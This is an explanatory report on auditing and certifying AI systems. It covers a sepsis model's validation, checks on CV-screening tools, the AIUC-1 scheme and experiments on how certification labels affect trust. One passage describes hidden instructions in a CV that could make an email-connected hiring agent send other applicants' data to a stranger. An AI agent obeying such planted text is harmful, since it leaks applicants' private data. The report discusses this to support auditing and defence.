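In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. It did better than the first version at all four, but its performance still differed quite a bit between them.

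| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and if Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would get many more false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were false more often than Oregon's because far fewer of its patients had sepsis.

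Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which are harder to predict. Michigan and Oregon also treat more complicated cases. Hospital routines affect the model's performance too, because it cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals get those results faster than others. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before the model had a usable score, and the researchers excluded them when calculating the 60% detection rate. That rate is therefore equivalent to detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

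The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and the study used those orders to help decide who had sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. The study did not examine whether the model saved lives.

Vendors' figures are sometimes close to what outside studies find. Patel and colleagues combined outside studies of several Epic models and found an average AUROC of 0.79 for one that predicts when patients will deteriorate, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. But for a model that predicts the end of life, they found 0.76, while Epic had reported 0.89. A hospital cannot tell from the vendor's figure alone whether that figure is too high, so both groups of researchers recommend that hospitals test the models locally.

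### What varies between employers

The 40 employers in the invented case differ in similar ways. One receives CVs mostly from recent graduates, and another mostly from people changing careers. One has a web form with a separate box for each past job, while another accepts scanned documents, and the software may extract the wrong dates from them.

Recruiters also rely on the scores to different degrees. Suppose two employers both set the cut-off at 50. Recruiters at the first read every application above it. Recruiters at the second have a target for filling vacancies quickly, so they start with the highest score and stop when they have ten good candidates. If they rarely get below 85, the real cut-off is about 85, and an audit of pass rates at 50 would be a poor guide to who gets an interview. The auditor can find the real cut-off by checking which applications recruiters opened.

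### What the auditor checks on site

An employer's written policy may describe all of the following safeguards, so the auditor should try them out as well as read about them.

#### Use and human review

The auditor first compares the model's intended use with its actual use. The vendor sells the model for shortlisting applicants for office jobs, but a manager might also use it to score current staff and decide whom to make redundant, which nobody tested it for. The auditor can look for such uses by checking the people scored against the employer's vacancies and staff records.

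Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override or stop them. Recruiters who read only the applications that a screening model scores above a cut-off can correct it when it selects an unqualified person, but they never see the qualified people it rejects.

Suppose one employer asks a recruiter to confirm every rejection, and last month the recruiter confirmed 998 and overturned two. To check whether the model is really right that often, the auditor asks experienced recruiters to judge a random 200 of the 1,000 applications without seeing the scores. They consider 20 of them qualified, which suggests that about 100 of the 1,000 applicants were qualified and that the review caught only about 2% of them. If the log also shows that the recruiter got through all 1,000 in 50 minutes, or three seconds each, the recruiter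 was probably confirming rejections without reading the applications.

More time might not be enough, because people tend to defer to a computer's suggestion. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to under 50%. An employer could reduce this effect by having recruiters record their own judgement before they see the score.

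#### Logs, complaints and incidents

To check the logs, the auditor can pick ten rejected applicants and ask the employer to reconstruct each decision: which version scored the CV, what the score and cut-off were, and whether a person looked at it. The number of scores should also match the number of applications. If the employer received 12,000 applications but logged only 11,400 scores, someone needs to find out what happened to the other 600. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, so an auditor who visits once a year may find that half the year's logs are gone.

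New York's experience showed that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that applicants are satisfied. The auditor can submit a test complaint and see whether it reaches someone who can change the decision. An appeal is little use if the employer runs the same CV through the same model again. The auditor should also check how many appeals succeeded and whether those applicants got their interviews while the job was still open.

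An auditor can learn more about how an employer handles incidents from a rehearsal than from a written plan. The auditor might tell the employer that the current version gives a score of zero to some scanned CVs, then time how long the employer takes to identify the affected applicants, tell the vendor and reconsider the applications. The contract should also require the vendor to warn the other 39 employers.

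#### The power to switch off

Someone at the employer must have the authority to stop using the model without asking the vendor, and the employer must be able to screen applications without it. Suppose the employer receives 30,000 applications a year, or 120 per working day. Reading them all at four minutes each would take eight hours a day. An employer with a spare recruiter could do this, but one that has cut its recruitment team to the minimum could not, whatever its policy. The auditor can test this by asking the employer to work without the model for a day.

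Hospitals can become dependent in the same way. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of the sepsis model without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

### Eight new versions between visits

The hypothetical vendor releases a new version every six weeks. If the auditor finishes on the day version 4.2 goes live, employers will use that version for only six of the 52 weeks before the next yearly visit, and eight newer versions for the rest.

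An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the vendor's procedure for releasing all nine versions, but not how well they perform. The system-level audit covers only version 4.2. If the vendor states on its website only that "our CV-screening model is independently audited", an employer that signs up in week 40 may not realise that the auditor never examined the version it is buying.

Small changes can add up. Suppose the vendor approves a new version if it rejects at most one percentage point more of the qualified applicants than the previous version did. Version 4.2 rejects 20% of them, so the eighth release after it could reject 28% even though every release passed. The vendor should therefore compare each new version with the one the auditor examined as well as with its predecessor.

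The product may also change without a new version number. If the vendor built it on another company's general-purpose model, that company may update the model while the product is still called 4.2. The vendor can avoid this if the company lets it keep using a fixed version of the model.

Giving an AI agent new tools can matter more than replacing its model. An agent takes actions to reach a goal, instead of only producing a score or text. Suppose the vendor connects its model to email and a calendar so that it can ask applicants for missing documents and arrange interviews. Hidden instructions in a CV could previously change one score, but now they might make the agent email other people's applications to a stranger. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, points out that a one-off risk assessment is not enough, because an agent's behaviour can change with its tools and the responses it gets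 from other systems. The vendor's change log should therefore list every new tool and permission.

#### When the software stays the same

Results can also get worse without any update, a problem known as drift. For example, applicants may start using AI to write their CVs, so that good and bad candidates sound more alike. The employer might notice this because the scores would bunch together. But if the job changes and a skill that used to be essential no longer matters, the CVs and scores may look the same while the model selects the wrong people.

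To detect that kind of drift, the employer needs to know which applicants were qualified, including those the model rejected. It could have recruiters read 50 randomly chosen rejected applications a month. If 5% are normally from qualified people, the recruiters will find two or three. If the rate doubles to 10%, they will find about five, but they would also find five or more in one month out of ten by chance if the rate stayed at 5%. If all 40 employers did this and the vendor combined the results, the same doubling would raise the monthly total from about 100 to about 200, which is too large an increase to be chance.

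### Re-audits, monitoring and changes approved in advance

The simplest remedy is a list of events that trigger a new audit, such as a new underlying model, a new tool, a new type of job or a serious incident. This directs the auditor's time to the changes that matter most. However, the vendor usually decides whether a change matches an event on the list, and has a reason to understate big changes. Measurable triggers are harder to evade. For example, the contract could require a new audit if a new version changes the decision for more than 2% of a fixed set of CVs.

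Continuous monitoring does not depend on anyone reporting a change. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that audits at a single point in time cannot keep up with AI agents. They compare the problem to cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring of their defences. They found that the 13 AI auditing frameworks they reviewed relied on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require.

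Lupo and colleagues' framework breaks a general claim, such as "people oversee this system", into small checks that software can mark as passed or failed. A failed check counts against the general claim. They demonstrated this by applying Australia's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The framework also earned the rating "posture-ready" on their benchmark, but this is weak evidence because they designed both.

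Monitoring can produce too many alarms. If the vendor checks ten measures every month for each of the 40 employers, it makes 4,800 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the vendor would get about 240 false alarms a year, and staff would probably start to ignore them. Hospitals have the same problem with the new sepsis model. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The vendor could require a larger change before an alarm goes off, but it would then take longer to notice a real decline.

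A regulator can also approve changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the manufacturer of an approved medical device to apply again before making a significant change to it. Since 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still require one.

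The CV-screening vendor and its auditor could agree on a similar plan, for example one that lets the vendor retrain the model on recent applications for office jobs if each new version passes the agreed accuracy and fairness tests on 2,000 CVs that were not used to develop it. If a version failed, the vendor would have to go back to the previous one. Adding a new language or an email tool would fall outside the plan and require another audit. Under a related rule in the AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale do not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one.

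Such a plan suits a vendor that releases often because it sets the tests and limits before anyone knows the results. Its weakness is that the vendor runs the tests. Secret test CVs and unannounced back-checks of one or two versions a year, like those in Gujarat, would reduce this problem. The plan also doesn't address drift, so employers would still need some monitoring.

### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

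In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for AI agents. The certificate is valid for 12 months, but only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, a company that holds the certificate.

The tests use thousands of simulated attacks and difficult situations to check whether an agent invents facts, obeys hidden instructions, leaks data, uses its tools in unsafe ways or produces harmful output. According to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, the standard has 51 requirements in six areas. Sigman lists security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. The accountability requirements include a plan for failures and clear responsibility for the system. Sigman's summary does not mention comparing selection rates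 between groups, so an employer would still need a separate fairness test for a hiring agent.

Quarterly tests would help the invented vendor's customers, but less than they might expect. Tests in weeks 0, 13, 26 and 39 would cover four of the year's nine versions. For about 18 weeks of the year, employers would be using a version that had already passed, compared with six weeks under a yearly audit. For the other 34 weeks, they would depend on the vendor's own tests.

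In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering with AIUC that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. A "type 2" report covers how well those controls worked over a period, often several months, but does not test how an AI agent behaves. The pairing therefore gives a buyer evidence about both the company and the agent. The SOC 2 criteria may soon change, since the AICPA is taking comments on a revision until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

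#### Who sells AIUC-1 and how independent it is

AIUC owns the standard and sells services related to it. According to Sigman, AIUC's staff look for gaps in a company's safeguards, help the company close them and then run the technical tests. An audit firm makes the final assessment. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier of management systems could not advise its client in this way. The separate audit firm is a partial safeguard, but it considers test results from AIUC, which helped the company prepare for the tests.

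Other participants also have more than one role. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, holds a certificate and is a technical contributor to the standard. Fieldguide sells software to auditors, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) quotes an AIUC co-founder saying that Fieldguide's agents are certified and its platform supports AIUC-1 audits. The accounting firm KPMG has had an agent certified and is joining the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape the standards. As on the European standards committee, these companies' expertise is useful, but they have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet.

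Insurance could give AIUC a reason to be strict. ElevenLabs, for example, received AI insurance together with its certification. If AIUC has to pay part of the cost of damage caused by a certified agent, it could lose money by passing a bad one. This incentive works best for losses that a customer notices and claims for, such as a leaked database, and much less well for harm to wrongly rejected applicants.

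Most of what is known about AIUC-1 in practice comes from firms that audit under it or hold its certificate. Desai calls the pairing with SOC 2 promising, but Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor. Sigman, who also works there, explains the procedure but gives no figures on how often certified agents fail in use. Stronger evidence would come from an outside team that tried the same new attacks on certified and uncertified agents, or from a comparison of their insurance claims. In the meantime, a buyer can ask for the latest quarterly results and check that they name the version and tools the buyer is about to use.

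## Whether a certificate changes what people trust and use

Recruiters and job applicants rarely read audit reports. At most, they see a label on a screen or the words "independently certified" in an email. Several research teams have tested how such labels affect trust in AI. Some found large gains and others almost none. Most of the experiments could not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

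### Trust, intention and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "This system is competent." Intention to use is a person's prediction of whether they will use the system. Reliance is behavior, such as a recruiter following the model's recommendation.

A change in how much people trust an AI system may not bring a similar change in how much they use it. In the robo-advisor experiment by Tausch and colleagues, differences in stated trust explained only about 24% of the variation in how much people chose to invest. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on an AI assistant.

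*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) says that users should ideally examine a system's outputs and rely on the system according to how accurate those outputs are. Accepting outputs without checking them is over-reliance, which researchers also call automation bias, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance.

Suppose a recruiter in the invented case reviews 1,000 recommendations from the CV-screening model, 800 of them right and 200 wrong. The employer then adds a certification label to the recruiter's screen.

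| | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 720 of 800 | 780 of 800 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 80 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| All recommendations followed | 80% | 94% |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 82% |

The recruiter now relies on the model more and makes 20 more mistakes. A vendor that measured only trust or use would call the label a success. Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability, is therefore a better aim than more trust.

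A certificate can help an employer judge whether a hiring model is good enough overall. The employer needs to know this if its recruiters never open applications that score below a cut-off, because the model is then deciding whom to reject. If recruiters instead see the score beside each CV, they have to judge each score individually, and a certificate can't help with that because it doesn't show which scores are wrong.

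Researchers have to attach a label to both good and bad systems to find out whether it improves calibration. Most of the experiments below used imaginary systems that never produced a right or wrong answer, so they could measure only whether trust rose.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 people and a later survey of 302 others, who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. The study used a real label that a Swiss foundation awards to digital services after auditing them against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

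Each survey participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as route planning, and one high-stakes use, such as hiring. They rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. They then read about the label and rated the same systems again, knowing that both had received it.

| Average rating | Without label | With label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
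| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

These are small to medium effects, and people's responses varied widely. For high-stakes trust, the standard deviation of the change was 18 points, about twice the average increase.

The design probably exaggerates the effect of the label. Every participant rated the systems, read about a label and then rated them again, so participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. No comparison group rated the systems twice without a label. The survey also measured trust with a single question. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although it took no part in the research.

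*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided the repeated ratings by showing the label to only some participants. In the first two studies, people imagined applying for a job through a fictional system, MyJob, which would decide whether to invite them to an interview. These participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, mostly lived in Germany and had an average age of 28. The third study used a larger British sample, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and half of its participants rated a low-stakes system that recommended music or television series.

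The researchers measured two kinds of trust on a seven-point scale: whether people thought the system was competent, and whether they thought it was honest and cared about them. The label raised both. The table gives the difference between people who saw a label and people who did not.

| Study | Participants | Label | Trust in competence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
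| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | With seven requirements listed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | With seven requirements listed | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The longer label raised trust more than the simple one, although it only named the requirements and gave no evidence of how well the system met them. The same label's effect on intention to use was about four times as large in the second study as in the third. The label worked about equally well at high and low stakes, so the low-stakes systems do not explain the difference. The third study's estimate deserves more weight because its sample was larger and more representative.

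When de Almeida and colleagues controlled for trust, the label had no significant effect on intention, as would be expected if audits increase adoption by increasing trust. But participants rated trust and intention in the same questionnaire, so anyone who liked the sound of the system would probably have scored high on both. Intention also means little for job applicants, who seldom have a choice about whether the system is used.

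### What a label does to products without one

Participants in the third study rated two systems in a row, and the second never had a label. When the first system had a label, people rated the second's competence 3.92 on average, compared with 4.21 when neither had one. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32.

Some loss of trust in uncertified products is reasonable. Suppose 60 of 100 screening tools on the market are good, and the vendors of 20 good tools and 10 bad ones apply for a certificate. If 19 of the good tools and three of the bad ones pass the audit, 78 tools remain uncertified, of which 41 are good. The chance that an uncertified tool is good is then about 53%, down from 60% before certification. If the vendors of 55 good tools had applied and 52 had passed, along with the same three bad ones, only eight of the 45 uncertified tools would be good,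 or about 18%.

As Scharowski and colleagues point out, people cannot tell whether a product without a label failed the audit or never had one. How much a missing label should count against a product therefore depends on how many vendors have applied, which the public seldom knows. A small vendor that cannot afford certification may lose customers' trust even though its product has not changed. A public list of applicants and results would help, but vendors might then avoid applying because they fear failing publicly.

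The experiment may overstate this effect because the researchers told participants that the second system had not received a label. In ordinary life, people may not notice that a label is missing.

### Experiments in which labels made little difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to trust an institution, so part of this difference may exist because some people are more trusting in general.

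Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an online bank. One group got an AI adviser with no information about quality checks. A second got an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German organisation well known for testing cars, and a third got one that had passed formal verification. A fourth group got a human adviser.

| | No information | Certified | Formally verified |
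|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the certificate's effect on trust runs from about −0.31 to +0.11 points. The top of that range is an eighth of a standard deviation, while the label in de Almeida's third study raised trust in competence by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the conflict between these results.

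The investment figures are less conclusive. The confidence interval for the certificate's effect runs from about −€4,800 to +€10,400, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile increase. The median investment was €50,000 with or without the certificate, but €65,000 with formal verification. Tausch and colleagues suggest that a seal might influence behaviour without people being aware of it, but acknowledge that their results are ambiguous.

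Formal verification did make people feel they better understood how the adviser worked (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 when they were given no information). They had learned very little about this, so some of their confidence may have been misplaced.

The researchers then told half of the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. This had a much larger effect than any certificate. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, even though the researchers had mentioned market conditions as one of the causes.

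People can therefore infer too much from results as well as from labels. Suppose a good screening model produces a successful hire 70% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, and an employer initially thinks the two are equally likely. After one successful hire, the chance that the model is good rises only to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. An employer that became confident after that one hire would make much the same mistake as Tausch's investors.

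### What remains after people use the system

An experiment presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, comes closer to testing calibration. The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, and the researchers varied whether the system had a certificate and how reliable it was. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting, summarizes the main results in *Certified But Imperfect*.

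Before people used the system, the certificate raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance (how carefully people intended to watch for errors) from 3.87 to 3.67. After they had used the system, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either, and both depended mainly on how reliable the system had been.

When the system performed badly, the certificate still lowered trust indirectly, because people had expected more of a certified system and were more disappointed by its errors. A vendor that gets a certificate for a poor product may therefore gain customers at first and then annoy them more than an uncertified rival would.

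Encouragingly, among people who used the unreliable system, those who had seen a certificate followed the system's correct advice more often. Those who hadn't seen one may have been too quick to dismiss everything it suggested. This measure covers only correct advice, though. In the recruiter example above, the label also led the recruiter to follow more correct recommendations, but the harm from the extra wrong ones outweighed the benefit.

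Experience can replace the first impression only if people find out when the system was wrong. The participants in this experiment and Tausch's investors could notice errors, but recruiters seldom see the good applicants that a screening model rejects. Suppose the model shortlists only applicants it scores very highly, so that 95% of the shortlist is qualified but 40% of qualified applicants are left off. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist may come to trust the model even more than the certificate first led them to.

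### Why the results disagree

The wording that participants read is probably a large part of the explanation. In de Almeida's third study, the researchers told participants that a label meant a system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy", then asked how trustworthy the system was. Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Both teams may have partly measured whether people believed what they had just read.

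Tausch's warning is a fair description of many real certificates, including those for ISO/IEC 42001. If a truthful explanation removes most of a label's effect, labels that greatly increase trust may do so because people misunderstand them. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same label and adding the warning for only one.

Familiarity with a certificate or label explains less of its effect than one might expect. Tausch and colleagues recruited their participants in Germany, where TÜV is well known, but the TÜV certificate had no significant effect. De Almeida and colleagues used a label they had invented, and it worked well even though nobody knew it.

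A certificate's effect may also depend on how much people already trust the system. Research on website seals suggests that a seal raises trust only up to a certain point, and Wischnewski and colleagues offered this as the reason their seals generally had no effect. Scharowski's results fit this explanation, because the label helped most where initial trust was lowest. Willingness to use the hiring system, which 66 people chose, rose from 36 to 64. But Tausch's participants rated their trust in the uncertified adviser at only 3.16 out of five, which left plenty of room for trust to rise.

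Scharowski and colleagues concluded that labels have more effect when the stakes are high, but de Almeida and colleagues found no such difference. De Almeida's study is better evidence on this point because it assigned people to high or low stakes at random, while Scharowski's participants picked their own examples. Neither study created real stakes, such as a job or loan that participants could lose. Tausch and colleagues, whose study used imaginary money, suspect that this made people pay less attention to the adviser's quality.

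The issuer's reputation could account for some of the null results. If a label raised trust by ten points among the half of participants who trusted its issuer and had no effect on the others, the average increase would be five points, which a small study could easily miss. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people, supports this explanation for hiring. Participants found an employer less attractive if it used AI instead of people to conduct selection interviews, partly because they thought the procedure was less fair. Their trust in the certification label was crucial to how fair they thought the procedure was and how attractive they found the employer.

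### What people say they want

People express much stronger support for labels in surveys than most of the experiments suggest. In Scharowski's survey, 81% preferred an AI system with a label, and 71% said a label would make them more likely to accept its decisions. Yet the average rating of the same systems rose by only five to nine points out of 100 with a label. These results are consistent, because someone who would rate an unlabelled system 50 and a labelled one 51 also prefers the labelled one. But a company that used the 81% to forecast sales would probably overestimate them.

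Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Todd and Seay in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. In their own robo-advisor experiment, however, certification made no significant difference. People may value a certificate when asked about it but overlook it when making an investment decision.

Large samples do not solve this problem. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is among the largest surveys on the subject and covers assurance mechanisms as well as trust. Over 48,000 people in 47 countries took part, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but the survey would still measure only what people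 think a safeguard would do to their trust, and they may be wrong about that.

Surveys and interviews are better evidence of which certifiers people accept. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) likewise found that consumers seemed to approve more of non-profit certifiers than of commercial ones.

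This is a problem today because private firms issue most AI certificates, and the companies they audit pay them. The vendor of the CV-screening model could name the national accreditation body alongside the certifier, but most applicants would not know what accreditation means. A well-known consumer organisation or trade union might persuade more of them, if it had the expertise to judge the audit.

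Another study from CHI 2026 compared interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 members of the public. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the study, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, both groups wanted independent certifiers and continued monitoring after certification. The lay participants viewed certification more favourably, while the experts said their trust would depend on how rigorous the process was.

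The experts also preferred a new check whenever the system was updated, while the lay participants preferred a yearly one. A yearly check would miss most of the invented vendor's releases. Public preferences are therefore useful for deciding who should issue a certificate, but they are a poor guide to how the audit should work.

### When a label makes people less careful

Some of Scharowski's interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". The fall in vigilance in the 644-person experiment suggests the worry was reasonable, though it was small and did not last once people had used the system. The risk is greater where users cannot see the system's errors.

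People can also misunderstand what a certifier checked. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that accountants awarded to online shops for sound business and security practices. Shoppers who saw it expected better products, which the accountants had not examined. Only two of Scharowski's 12 interviewees had expected "fair user interaction" to mean what it did on the Swiss label, compared with 11 for security.

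In the invented case, a recruiter who wrongly assumed the certifier had checked the scores might spend less time on the CVs of people near the cut-off, where the model makes many of its mistakes.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend adding performance figures to labels or publishing them alongside. For the CV-screening model, a label could read:

> Version 4.2, tested in June 2026. It rejected 20 of every 100 qualified applicants. The auditor did not test later versions.

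This would probably sell fewer licences than a simple mark of approval, but it would give recruiters a reason to keep checking and show them which kind of mistake to look for. De Almeida found that a longer label raised trust more than a short one, which suggests that extra detail need not put people off, although the longer label contained only favourable information.

Employers can also choose who sees the certificate. The purchasing manager needs it to compare vendors, but a recruiter judging individual applications gains little from seeing it beside every score. Leaving it off the recruiter's screen removes one reason to be less careful.

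The 40 employers could test whether the badge makes recruiters less likely to catch the model's errors. One recruiter at each employer would receive 20 applications that the model had scored wrongly, mixed in with ordinary ones. Half of the recruiters would see the badge and half would not, giving 400 planted errors in each group. If recruiters normally catch 60% of such errors and the badge reduced this to 50%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the 800 judgements were independent. They would not be fully independent, because some recruiters are more careful than others, so the employers would need more recruiters or a second round. They would also have to correct the planted scores afterwards so that no real applicant lost an interview.

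## Whether certification leads firms to adopt AI

A company that trusts an AI system may still not buy it, because it also needs work for the system to do, staff who can use it and money to pay for it. Official surveys suggest that a lack of these holds back more companies than doubts about AI's reliability do.

### What firms say holds them back

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is a telephone survey of 3,503 UK businesses, carried out between January and April. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that 32% of businesses used AI, up from 16% a year earlier, while 38% considered it irrelevant to their organisation. Of those that had not adopted AI, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or a proven return. Limited skills or understanding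 were a problem for 67% of firms using AI and 78% of those planning to use it.

*AI Adoption Research*, the previous year's survey by the UK's technology department (DSIT), also asked about trust. Most firms had some concerns but said these had neither stopped nor delayed their use of AI. Firms that did not use AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they did not understand how it would work in their business. Some firms asked for clearer regulation and industry standards, along with funding, training and proven examples.

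Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that have considered AI but do not use it why they don't. The table shows the 2025 answers from firms with at least ten employees, taken from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article by the AI Council at BCCI, which advises the Bulgarian chamber of commerce.

| Reason | Share of these firms | What an audit could do |
|---|---|---|
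| Lack of expertise | 70% | Help the firm choose a product, but not use it |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% | Supply evidence of compliance, but not settle what the law means |
| Data protection concerns | 53% | Check how the vendor handles data |
| AI not useful to the firm | 18% | Nothing |

In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that only about 2% of all medium-sized and large firms called AI not useful, and concludes that most firms see its value. But the question went only to firms that had considered AI without using it, which made up 11% of the total in the Bulgarian article's figures. Another 20% already used AI, and the remaining 69% had never considered it. The UK survey, which asked everyone, suggests that many of the firms that had never considered AI would have called it not useful.

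An audit standard could have only a limited effect on adoption. About 54% of that 11%, or 6% of all EU firms, cited legal uncertainty. If a standard removed this uncertainty completely and all of these firms then adopted AI, the share of firms using it would rise from 20% to 26%. Most of these firms probably lacked expertise too. If the two answers were unrelated, only about 1.8% of all firms would have cited legal uncertainty but not a lack of expertise.

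The best argument for certification is that some firms reporting a "lack of expertise" may have nobody who can judge an AI tool. A small charity in that position could rely on a good certificate when choosing a screening tool. But the charity may also have nobody who can connect the tool to its application form and notice when the scores go wrong, and a certificate would not help with that. The surveys do not separate these two problems, so they may understate how many firms an audit could help.

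*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024), which analysed the US Census Bureau's business survey, found that the main reason firms did not use AI was that it did not seem applicable to their business. In Britain, 41% of firms with ten or more employees told the Office for National Statistics in June 2026 that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI. Firms that reported a barrier cited lack of expertise and cost more often than regulation.

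Cost is the one barrier that an audit can easily make worse, because the vendor will try to recover the fee from its customers.

### What a company gains from a certificate

A certificate can save a vendor time even if it changes nobody's opinion of AI. Large buyers send vendors long questionnaires about security, data and testing. Suppose the vendor of the invented CV-screening model receives 60 of these a year from prospective customers, and each takes ten hours to complete. If a certificate covers enough of the questions to save four hours each time, the vendor saves 240 hours a year, worth £12,000 at £50 an hour.

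Buyers can also require certification in their contracts. An employer might make renewal depend on the vendor keeping its certificate, and require the vendor to report any suspension within a week. Some buyers refuse uncertified suppliers altogether, as Microsoft does for certain high-risk uses. This gives vendors a strong reason to get certified, but it may only move orders from uncertified vendors to certified ones.

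Buyers in defence and security have particular reasons to want outside checks. A report from Imperial College London lists the serious consequences of errors, the need to test vendors' claims and a shortage of skilled government staff. It also found that confusion about what assurance firms offer, barriers to sharing information and slow procurement hold demand back.

#### Insurance

techUK's *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025) connects AI assurance with insurance. As Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* summarises the argument, safer systems would earn lower premiums, which would give companies a reason to make their systems safer. Some insurers are instead trying to avoid the risk. According to State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, an unsigned guide for buyers, the insurer WR Berkley has written an exclusion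 for any claim arising from AI, and standard exclusions that any insurer can adopt took effect in January 2026. The guide adds that insurers that do cover AI first ask for documented governance.

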